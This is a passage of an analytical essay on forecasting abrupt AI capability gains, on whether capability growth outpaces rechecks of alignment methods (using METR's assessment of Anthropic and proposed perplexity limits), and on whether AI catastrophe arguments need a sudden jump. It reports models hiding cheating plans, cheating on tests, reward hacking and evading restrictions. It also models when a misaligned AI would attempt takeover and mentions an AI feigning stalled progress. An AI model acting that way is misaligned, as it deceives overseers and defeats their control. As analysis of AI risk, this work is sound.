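Howe then tried to make the rule fail by using a language where knowing the previous token is useful in itself. The first head formed even in ten networks that could not develop induction, and the rule raised a false alarm in all of them. When the rule also required an early improvement in copying, it raised no false alarms in these networks or in ten similar ones trained on the original language. But by the same 3 / n rule that applies to a model's clean record, 20 runs without a false alarm still allow a false alarm rate of up to about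 15%.

The timing prediction also needed correction, because halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the appearance of induction. A proportional rule, which puts induction at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm sounds, worked better and was right in all five runs of another advance test.

These are the best forecasts of an abrupt gain so far, though for a narrow ability in tiny networks. They also required a known mechanism and many training runs for calibration, whereas a frontier developer usually trains one model of each size. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same ability can arrive at very different times with different random seeds. Barez and colleagues describe a more encouraging result: most runs developed at similar stages, though a few differed substantially. The order of events may carry over better than the timing.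 In all seven series of public language models that Howe examined, the first head formed before induction did.

### Jumps that give no warning

Some transitions may give no detectable warning. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes the distinction physicists draw between continuous transitions, in which measurable fluctuations grow as the change approaches, and discontinuous ones, in which the system jumps from one state to another.

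The theory behind the LLC shows how a jump like this could happen in learning. It concerns Bayesian inference, which weighs every possible parameter setting against the data. After n examples, most of the weight goes to the region of settings with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × log n

Suppose a simple region has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 20. Bayesian inference favours the simple region until about 9,100 examples, and the complex one after that. The odds go from 20 to 1 against the complex region to 20 to 1 in its favour over fewer than 700 examples. Neither region changes during the switch, so someone who examined only the simple one would see no sign of it. However, gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues say the connection between the two is still unclear.

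*Entropy Collapse* (Truong and Truong, 2025) makes the stronger claim that systems trained repeatedly on their own output lose variety abruptly, without the usual warning signs of rising variance and slower recovery from disturbances. The paper's own stability calculation seems to contradict this, because it implies that recovery from small disturbances does slow as the threshold approaches. The model also describes a loss of variety rather than a gain in ability.

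### Abilities that tests do not bring out

A forecast can also come too late because the model already has the ability. At checkpoints where Billa's networks could not yet do a task, a simple classifier trained on their internal states could already extract the right answer. After release, a larger token budget or better tools can also reveal an ability that the developer's tests missed.

Fine-tuning a model before testing it, as Snell and colleagues do, reduces this risk. They do not know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already has or makes the ability form sooner. They also expect it to work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

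Some behaviour is too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Barez and colleagues describe a method that records how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to each prompt in a small sample. It then uses the highest of those probabilities to estimate the risk across up to a thousand times as many prompts. This helps predict what an existing model will do in wide use, but not what its successor will be able to do.

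### What a forecast would have to specify

For outsiders to judge an advance forecast, it would have to state:

- the ability, the test for it and the score that counts as success
- the tools, fine-tuning and token budget that testers will use
- a range of training steps, compute or dates, with a probability
- the rule that triggers the alarm, published before the run starts
- how often that rule gives a false alarm in models that never gain the ability

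For example, a forecaster might give an 80% chance that a model, with 50 million tokens per attempt, will complete at least half of 40 specified network attacks before its training compute doubles. Nobody has yet published a successful forecast of this kind for a dangerous ability.

The warning must also leave time to act. If Howe's proportional rule held for a large model, the warning for an ability that appears on day 60 of training would come on about day 50. Ten days may be enough to restrict access or prepare a test, but probably not to develop a new alignment method.

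False alarms limit what developers can do with a warning. Suppose a developer monitors 100 abilities, five of which are about to appear, using a rule that catches 90% of real cases and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others. It can expect between four and five real alarms and about as many false ones. With a false alarm rate of 15%, about three-quarters of the alarms would be false. Developers could accept that if each alarm led only to a few days of extra testing, but they would be unlikely to stop a major training run every time.

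## Is capability growing faster than alignment can be rechecked?

A developer that can't forecast a jump in capability can still retest its alignment methods regularly and fix any that have stopped working. This is enough only if capability doesn't grow too much between checks.

### A simple condition

Suppose a developer checks all its alignment methods on its best model, from the judges used in training to the behavioural tests, and repeats the check after a time T. In the meantime, it puts new models to work, at least internally. If capability grows at a rate g, it rises by gT between checks. A model that comes out above trend adds a jump, J. The methods have a safety margin, m, which is how far above the last tested level they keep working. Capability outruns them when

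J + gT > m

In this example, T is 0.25 years and the margin is an invented 5 index points. Anthropic's record-setting models were gaining 13.6 points a year before Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 5.8 points above that trend. More recently, they have gained about 29 points a year.

| Case | J | g | J + gT | With a margin of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate, no jump | 0 | 13.6 | 3.4 | Safe |
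| Old rate, jump like Mythos Preview | 5.8 | 13.6 | 9.2 | Outrun |
| Recent rate, no jump | 0 | 29 | About 7.3 | Outrun |

More frequent checks help against steady growth. With this margin, a developer could go about 4.4 months between checks at the old rate and about two months at the recent one. The jump of 5.8 points is larger than the whole margin, so the methods would fail even if the developer had checked them the day before. The developer would have to keep the new model out of use until it had checked that model too.

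A developer can't measure the margin, m, directly without already relying on it, because the measurement requires a model more capable than any the developer has checked. If m were 3, capability would outgrow the margin in all three cases in the table, and if it were 10, in none of them. Experiments on smaller models give only hints. For instance, the best training methods that AI agents devised for known alignment failures still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but a ratio of model sizes can't be converted into index points.

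Each method presumably has its own margin. Refusal training might still work after a gain of ten points, while a monitor that depends on written reasoning might fail after two. The condition also treats capability as a single number, so it misses cases where a new training method defeats a safeguard while scores stay the same.

### How fast is capability growing?

The rate of 29 points a year is dprkay's reading of the trend line on METR's chart of Anthropic's models. It fits METR's estimate, in its assessment of the company, that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Dividing 29 by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year, close to Anthropic's own figures.

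*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports a wide 95% confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate. That is roughly 23 to 43 points a year, which would use up between 5.7 and 10.7 points of margin in three months. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, only 4.2 points would be used up in three months, and a margin of 5 would hold.

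METR estimates an overall doubling, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, for well-specified tasks, but is unsure how far this extends to other work. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Judging by Anthropic's public models alone, Mythos Preview seemed instead to have raised scores once, after which the old rate resumed. Mowshowitz considers that a fair reading of the public models, but thinks the unreleased ones on METR's chart rule it out. A jump may still be part of the explanation, since dprkay found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before. In that case, J and g both rose in the same year. But dprkay cautions that the error bars are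 very large and the pattern may be noise.

The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss has sped up far more, about sevenfold since February 2026. By Cotra and Denain's figures, three months of progress now lowers the loss by about 0.039, up from about 0.006.

According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and the company expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent rate, compared with nearly three years at the old rate.

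Putting a sevenfold increase in g into the condition would be a mistake, though, because the capability indices show no matching break, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. If so, a model can become much better at predicting the next token without improving as much at working through a long problem. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

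The acceleration in loss may also be temporary, if gw is right that OpenAI was working through a backlog of delayed research and unused compute. The timing fits this explanation, since gw estimates that GPT-6.2, the next big improvement after the base model Spud, came five or six months later, long enough for one of the largest training runs. If this explanation is right, the gain is closer to a jump spread over several models than to a lasting change in g, and the rate should fall once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

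The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact, a possibility that thezvi doubts but does not rule out.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If a backlog caused the acceleration, g will fall back. If AI systems caused it by doing more of the research, g could keep rising as they improve.

METR leans towards the second explanation for Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

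The evaluators had unusually good access. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. But because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

nostalgebraist has a rival explanation. OpenAI's similar acceleration came in 2024, when programming agents were too weak to deserve the credit, and Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. That would make the doubling a one-off. There is some evidence of other causes too. Of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor, and another favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

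Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out in three steps how much AI would have to help researchers to double the rate of progress.

1. Capability depends on training compute and on better methods, which let a developer get more from the same compute. If the two normally contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
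2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that weights them equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so it takes four to nine times as much labour to find methods two to three times as fast.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still. Cotra's rough guess is ten times.

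Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain, which agrees surprisingly well with the calculation. But this is weak support, because METR suspected that staff had overestimated their gains from Mythos Preview. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling, which nostalgebraist disputes.

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 treats such a doubling as a warning. Its threshold is twice the fastest rate of progress sustained before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

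Whether g will keep rising is a separate question, which Davidson (2026) analyses as a loop in *Updates from METR report*. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident in the first link, because about two years of progress on the index seems to have produced a lot of extra labour.

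They changed Davidson's view of the second link only slightly. Progress sped up without faster growth in compute, so a shortage of compute for experiments does not block all gains from extra labour. The shortage could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. Some new methods may also work only at larger scales, which developers can't reach without more compute. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that the second link could still hold or fail.

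Forecasters have already underestimated g. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A developer that had scheduled its tests using that forecast would now be testing too rarely. If g doubled again, to 58 points a year, a margin of 5 points would last about a month.

### How long does a recheck take?

In their safety frameworks, AI developers have committed to testing models at intervals set by both time and compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, called for tests of dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six, partly to avoid rushed testing. Google DeepMind aimed, in its May 2024 framework,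 to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for a test whenever effective compute more than doubled.

A testing interval based on effective compute gets shorter when progress speeds up, but a calendar interval does not. At 13.6 points a year, testing every six months instead of every three raises the progress between tests from 3.4 points to 6.8. At 29 points a year, the six-month figure is 14.5 points. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, called for a published risk report every three to six months.

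These rules all set how often a developer has to test or report, which is different from how long it takes to find and fix a problem. Episodes from the past few years give a rough idea of how long that takes. The last two columns show how far capability would rise if the same work took as long today.

| Work | Time taken | Points at 13.6 a year | Points at 29 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alignment review of Mythos Preview | 24 hours | 0.04 | 0.08 |
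| Internal use of Mythos Preview before its announcement | 6 weeks | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 11 weeks | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Partial fix for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on tests | 3 months | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| METR's review of the risk from Anthropic's July models | 16 weeks | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| InstructGPT, after GPT-3 | 20 months | 22.7 | 48.3 |

The 24-hour review was the quickest check, but it missed behaviour that six weeks of internal use uncovered. By the time METR published its outside review of the July models, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

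The example of InstructGPT suggests that new alignment methods take the longest, but it may not be typical, since OpenAI had no such delay when it trained its reasoning models to think through its safety rules.

Faster capability growth (g) does no harm if the time developers take to recheck their methods (T) shrinks in proportion, because gT stays the same. AI can speed up some of this work, and METR used free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse data. But the people doing the checking may not have the best tools. Lorica points out that Anthropic's researchers work with unreleased models to which METR did not have unrestricted access.

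Outsiders also don't know how much effort Anthropic puts into capabilities and how much into safety. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between the two. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### Limits tied to perplexity

Developers could also slow capability gains until the checks catch up. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure for this, and published OpenAI's figures as a first step. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each lab would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Capability would therefore stop rising at each limit until the methods had been rechecked, however long that took.

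One advantage of perplexity for this purpose is that it can be measured for every base model, including those that already score near the top of the usual benchmarks. It also captures gains from better pretraining methods. A limit on compute alone would miss gains from better methods of any kind, which seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration. A METR employee quoted by thezvi makes this point in a personal capacity, and thinks perplexity is much better than compute but isn't sure it is exactly the right metric. Kaplan says developers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

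The first difficulty is deciding where to set the loss limits. Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a guess about which abilities lie just beyond it. Comparing companies is also hard, because scores depend on the tokeniser and dataset. thezvi would be content at first to track each company's own figures over time.

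Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He agreed on the aim and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he objected that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning has been the main source of reward hacking. A limit on loss set just below that of OpenAI's GPT-4o would also have permitted o3, which scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. That gain is more than four times the invented margin.

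Ivanov found that at a given perplexity, open models still improved about half as fast as they did overall, which suggests how fast capability might grow under a strict limit. If frontier models did the same, a limit would roughly halve g from Epoch AI's 14 points a year, and a margin of 5 points would last almost nine months instead of four. Developers would still have to retest while they waited at the limit. Capability might also grow faster than this in practice, because those open models were not under a limit, and labs that could no longer improve their pretraining would have more reason to work on reinforcement learning.

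Kaplan also worries, in Lorica's summary, that labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. A limit might then hold g down while unused improvements accumulate, leading to a jump later. Suppose a lab waits for a year at a limit and finds improvements worth six points that it can use only in a new pretraining run. When the lab is allowed to cross the limit, its first new model gains all six points at once, and J alone exceeds a margin of 5. gw's account of OpenAI's pretraining describes a similar backlog that built up by accident.

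Pachocki's version offers some protection against this, because a lab could cross only after it got better at understanding and monitoring its models, which should widen the margin. The increase would be as hard to measure as the margin itself.

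## Does the case for alignment breakdown need a sudden jump?

If developers recheck their alignment methods too rarely, steady growth in capability can outpace those methods just as a sudden jump can. Some of the argument for catastrophe could therefore hold even if Soares's sharp left turn never happens.

In 2022 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind broke the sharp left turn into separate claims, which makes it easier to see where the argument relies on suddenness:

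- An AI system's capabilities will generalise to many domains that nobody trained it for.
- Alignment techniques that worked on earlier systems will fail during this transition.
- People will be unable to intervene, either to prevent the transition or to align the system.

The claim about capabilities does not require a sudden jump. The claim is that abilities in different domains might all generalise at the same time, and an optional addition is that they might do so in a phase transition, an abrupt change in kind. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that this could happen if many skills improve steadily but one missing skill holds them all back. For example, a system that came to understand its own training and deployment could suddenly make better use of everything else it knew. They also describe slower routes, such as a model with a memory that might accumulate knowledge for a long time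 before it became dangerous. Alignment methods would seem to work until then.

The claim that alignment methods fail does not depend on how fast capabilities grow either. A method can stop working because a new system gets its abilities in a different way, as Byrnes worries, or because the system is much more capable.

Suddenness matters most to the claim that people cannot intervene. If they fail to intervene because they don't notice the change, it probably happened very quickly, unless they weren't paying attention. But if they notice it and still can't solve the alignment problem before the change is complete, it could take years.

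A member of the team later wrote that a more widely shared account of AI risk includes the claims about broad capabilities and failed intervention but not the phase transition. It requires only a weaker claim about alignment methods, such as that tools for reading a model's internals fail to detect deception in a more powerful system.

### Three versions of the argument

| Version | What goes wrong | Does it need a discontinuity? | What would count against it |
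|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | A system becomes dangerous before anyone can respond | Yes, or growth too fast to react to | Models approach dangerous abilities in small steps, with time to test each one |
| Threshold | Capability rises smoothly past the point where an attempted takeover would succeed | No | Behaviour when little is at stake reliably predicts behaviour when much more is, or no AI gets near that point |
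| Drift | Capability gradually outpaces alignment and human control | No | Checks and human oversight keep up as AI systems take over more work |

The jump version of the argument can be tested most directly against the history of AI progress. The largest recent jumps put models months ahead of trend, not decades, which counts against this version. However, those models were well below the level that Soares considers dangerous, and a new way of building AI might not follow the old trend.

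The drift version has no decisive moment. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes a future in which business carries on in a decentralised way, only faster, and still ends badly. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and some lineages of them will set out to spread as far as they can. A single such lineage can start using up the resources that everyone else depends on. No individual AI has to change its behaviour abruptly.

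A gradual loss of control could still end in a sudden disaster. Christiano has described a world that depends on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they all failed together. That dependence would build up over years, but a war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a rapid cascade of failures.

### The first critical try

The threshold version depends on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". Developers can learn from mistakes with weak systems, but if they make one with a system strong enough to kill everyone, nobody will be left to learn from it.

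Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) defines the critical point as the moment AI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, people's safety depends on what the AI chooses to do. The definition applies however quickly the AI reached that point.

Carlsmith points out that having only one try is not alarming in itself. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water could not learn from the mistake if the water were deadly, but it almost certainly isn't. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. The concern about AI therefore depends on whether weaker systems are similar enough to dangerous ones for practice on them to carry over.

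Yudkowsky and Soares think the case does not need a sudden jump. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide AI development into a period before AI could kill everyone and a period after. The book's online supplement compares testing an AI in the first period to testing whether a co-worker named Bob would make a good dictator by making him the mock dictator of a small town. Bob might behave well there because the townspeople can still beat him up, so the test reveals little about what he would do with an army. Developers could try to simulate a real opportunity to seize power, but they would be relying on an untested theory of how the AI's mind works.

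A commenter on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* replied that there would be many Bobs. Some would work as interns, later ones as managers, and still later ones might run a town and then a province. The argument requires every Bob to hide its intentions perfectly, even when it can't yet do its other jobs perfectly. The commenter thought people would be much more likely to see increasingly large failures along the way.

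Another objection is that "first try" is the wrong name. If people had already aligned many general AI systems before one gained a decisive advantage, aligning that one would be closer to a last try. This is a fair point about the name, but the difficulty remains, because success with the earlier systems would still have to carry over to the one with the decisive advantage.

Max Harms (2025), an alignment researcher, makes a similar point in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Clara Collier's review of the book. Collier argued that continuous progress, even if fairly fast, would give people more than one shot. Harms compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid. Earlier space missions would provide relevant experience, but people would still have only one chance, since the consequences of a miss would be global and irreversible. He also notes that the AI in the book's main scenario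 cannot improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the scenario that way to show that their argument does not need an intelligence explosion.

### When would a misaligned AI show itself?

Whether there is a warning before the threshold is reached depends on how patient a misaligned AI would be. Carlsmith notes that successive systems may have better and better chances of takeover, with no exact point at which it becomes possible.

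Suppose each new model's chance of success is ten percentage points higher than the last one's, starting at 5%, and a misaligned model makes an attempt once its chance exceeds 30%. The first attempt then comes at 35%, so it has a 65% chance of failing and alerting everyone. If a capability jump instead raises the chance from 25% to 95% between one model and the next, the first attempt has only a 5% chance of failing.

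But if misaligned models wait until their chance of success exceeds 90%, the first attempt has a 95% chance even when progress is smooth. Smooth progress therefore helps much more against impatient models than against patient ones. A model might be impatient because it expects developers to replace it with one that has different goals, or patient because it expects later models to share its goals. The commenter who described the many Bobs considers it unlikely that later models would share them.

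Carlsmith thinks developers should try to keep any single AI from reaching the threshold. In principle, they could do this by keeping power spread out and defences strong. But stopping a superintelligent hacker may require other superintelligent systems, and all of them together might be able to take over. Cutting off communication between them could prevent them from coordinating, but many systems could still seize power separately at the same time, perhaps because a war had given each of them an opportunity.

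So a group of AIs can also cross the threshold gradually, without any individual AI standing out. This makes the threshold and drift versions harder to tell apart.

### What smooth progress offers

In his 2018 case for gradual progress, which AI Impacts quotes, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

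World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is growth of about 2.8% a year, compared with about 19% for a four-year doubling and 100% for a one-year doubling. "Slow" is therefore a relative term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had reserved it for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, and called one lasting months or years "moderate".

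The test can also give a misleading answer, because the economy may react late to AI that is improving smoothly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into an AI-driven part and everything else. Suppose the AI-driven part starts at 0.03% of output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output rises by only 39% over the first three years, then nearly triples in the fourth. This would count as fast under Christiano's test, although AI's growth rate never changed.

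The state of the world when the most dangerous systems arrive is what matters for alignment. Christiano expects that weaker AI will already have transformed the world by then, and that people will therefore have had years of experience with powerful systems and their failures.

Jan Kulveit (2022) develops this point in *Continuity Assumptions*. If progress is continuous, there must be systems between the harmless and the catastrophic, such as an AI that has started to deceive people but is still bad at it. Developers could repeatedly test a model for deception as it trained, and stop when the scores began to climb. They could then study a real example of deception and try out alignment methods on it. They might also be able to align a system about as capable as themselves, then use it to help align its successor.

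Kulveit thinks thirteen points in Yudkowsky's best-known argument for doom rely heavily on a discontinuity. But he doesn't claim that continuity makes AI safe. Even if developers aligned individual human-level systems almost perfectly, people could still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood.

*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that if progress is continuous, AI systems will not go straight from being helpful assistants to destroying the world, and people will see many smaller accidents first. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* bases a strategy on the same expectation. Even without a solution to alignment, developers could build many safeguards to catch and correct a misaligned model, much as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. The strategy depends on developers getting more than one attempt to align a model.

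### Why warnings might be wasted

An early failure is useful only if people understand it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI failures with the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line and redesign the cabin. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when an AI model misbehaves, developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

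Some evidence from reasoning models supports them. When OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, the model learned to hide its plans. Anthropic made Claude's cheating on programming tests rarer but did not eliminate it.

But the description is too bleak as a general account. When OpenAI's long-running model got around restrictions, the company developed safeguards that caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, though its response was less thorough than NASA's investigation and it didn't explain the failure in terms of the model's internal workings.

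Warnings may also be too small to alarm anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a disaster caused by a weak AI. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a bioweapon, developers might conclude that they needed a smarter model that was harder to trick. They point out that the Covid-19 pandemic did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak.

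Competition is the other difficulty. A commenter on Kulveit's essay expected AI to go from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence over a year or two, and expected that time to be wasted. The commenter thought the safety problems would have no easy solutions and that rivalry between developers would rule out a pause. A developer three months ahead of its nearest rival would fall behind if it stopped for six months to fix a problem.

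Another participant replied that a smaller disaster might already have convinced people the technology was dangerous, and that developers would have less reason to rush towards stronger AI systems if weaker ones were providing large economic benefits. A third worried that a misaligned AI could pretend to have stopped improving, so developers would not know when to halt.

Both sides agree that the time available matters. In the same discussion, the commenter who thought a year or two would be wasted said that thirty years would be "a different game". So in practice, a continuous rise in capability is as bad as a sudden jump if it is too steep for people to understand and fix a failure before much more capable systems arrive.

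### How much should smooth progress reassure anyone?

Let q be the chance of a sudden jump, a the chance of catastrophe if there is one, and b the chance of catastrophe if there isn't. The overall chance is

q × a + (1 − q) × b

Someone who learned for certain that progress would stay smooth would be left with b, so their estimate would fall by

q × (a − b)

Smooth progress should therefore reassure people who thought a jump was both likely and much more dangerous than steady growth. The figures below are invented to show how much the answer can vary.

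| View | q | a | b | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jump is the main danger | 50% | 40% | 5% | 22.5% | 5% |
| Both are dangerous, a jump more so | 30% | 50% | 20% | 29% | 20% |
| Crossing the threshold is almost always fatal | 50% | 98% | 95% | 96.5% | 95% |

Nobody can be certain that progress will stay smooth, because a smooth record so far doesn't guarantee it. If someone with the middle view halved q from 30% to 15% because of this record, their estimate would fall from 29% to 24.5%. It seems reasonable for someone without strong views either way to lower their estimate by roughly a sixth on the present record, or by about a third if they could be sure that progress would stay smooth. Either reduction would be substantial, but most of the risk would remain.

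The value of b can also change, because it depends on how fast smooth progress is. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are now advancing about twice as fast, which gives some reason to raise b. If the person with the middle view raised b from 20% to 30%, their final estimate would be at least 30%, slightly above their original estimate, even if they were certain no jump was coming.

Some researchers have become much more optimistic than this. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. His new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. Someone with the middle view could not justify such a large drop by smooth progress alone, and would also need evidence that alignment is easier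 than it had seemed.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that little so far rules out alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme.

### Why people read the same record differently

Part of the disagreement is about what smooth trends could show. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. A commenter on Kulveit's essay added that Yudkowsky and Soares expect some measures of AI progress to look smooth in hindsight, but not the ones that matter most in practice. On their view, a smooth benchmark trend is only weak evidence against them. Critics can fairly reply that a theory compatible with both smooth and jumpy trends gains no support from either.

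Defenders have also come to rely less on a jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that the case for AI risk moved away from an ultra-fast intelligence explosion because people became less confident in discontinuity, not because they abandoned its basic assumptions. The threshold version of the case predates the current evidence of smooth progress, so it is not merely a retreat from a failed prediction.

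People also disagree about which comparison fits AI. One commenter on *A non-review* observed that a machine built in America usually still works in Australia, so a change of setting does not by itself show that a method will fail. Yudkowsky and Soares instead use the example of Bob and his army, in which the new setting changes what Bob has to gain. Benchmark trends and counts of past jumps can't settle this disagreement.

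Kulveit suspects that people's intuitions about continuity come from a lifetime of scientific and mathematical reasoning, so a single new result rarely shifts them. He thinks intelligent people can usually reinterpret an observation to fit what they already believe.

Some results would still partly persuade some people. Another commenter on the same essay wanted current models to fail almost none of their alignment tests, including never deleting a user's code or lying in their written reasoning. Fully understanding GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, would also have helped, though neither result would have fully convinced that commenter. Someone else warned against aiming for near-zero failure rates, because researchers would then treat every fall in the rate as progress. The rate can also fall because a model has learned to recognise the tests.
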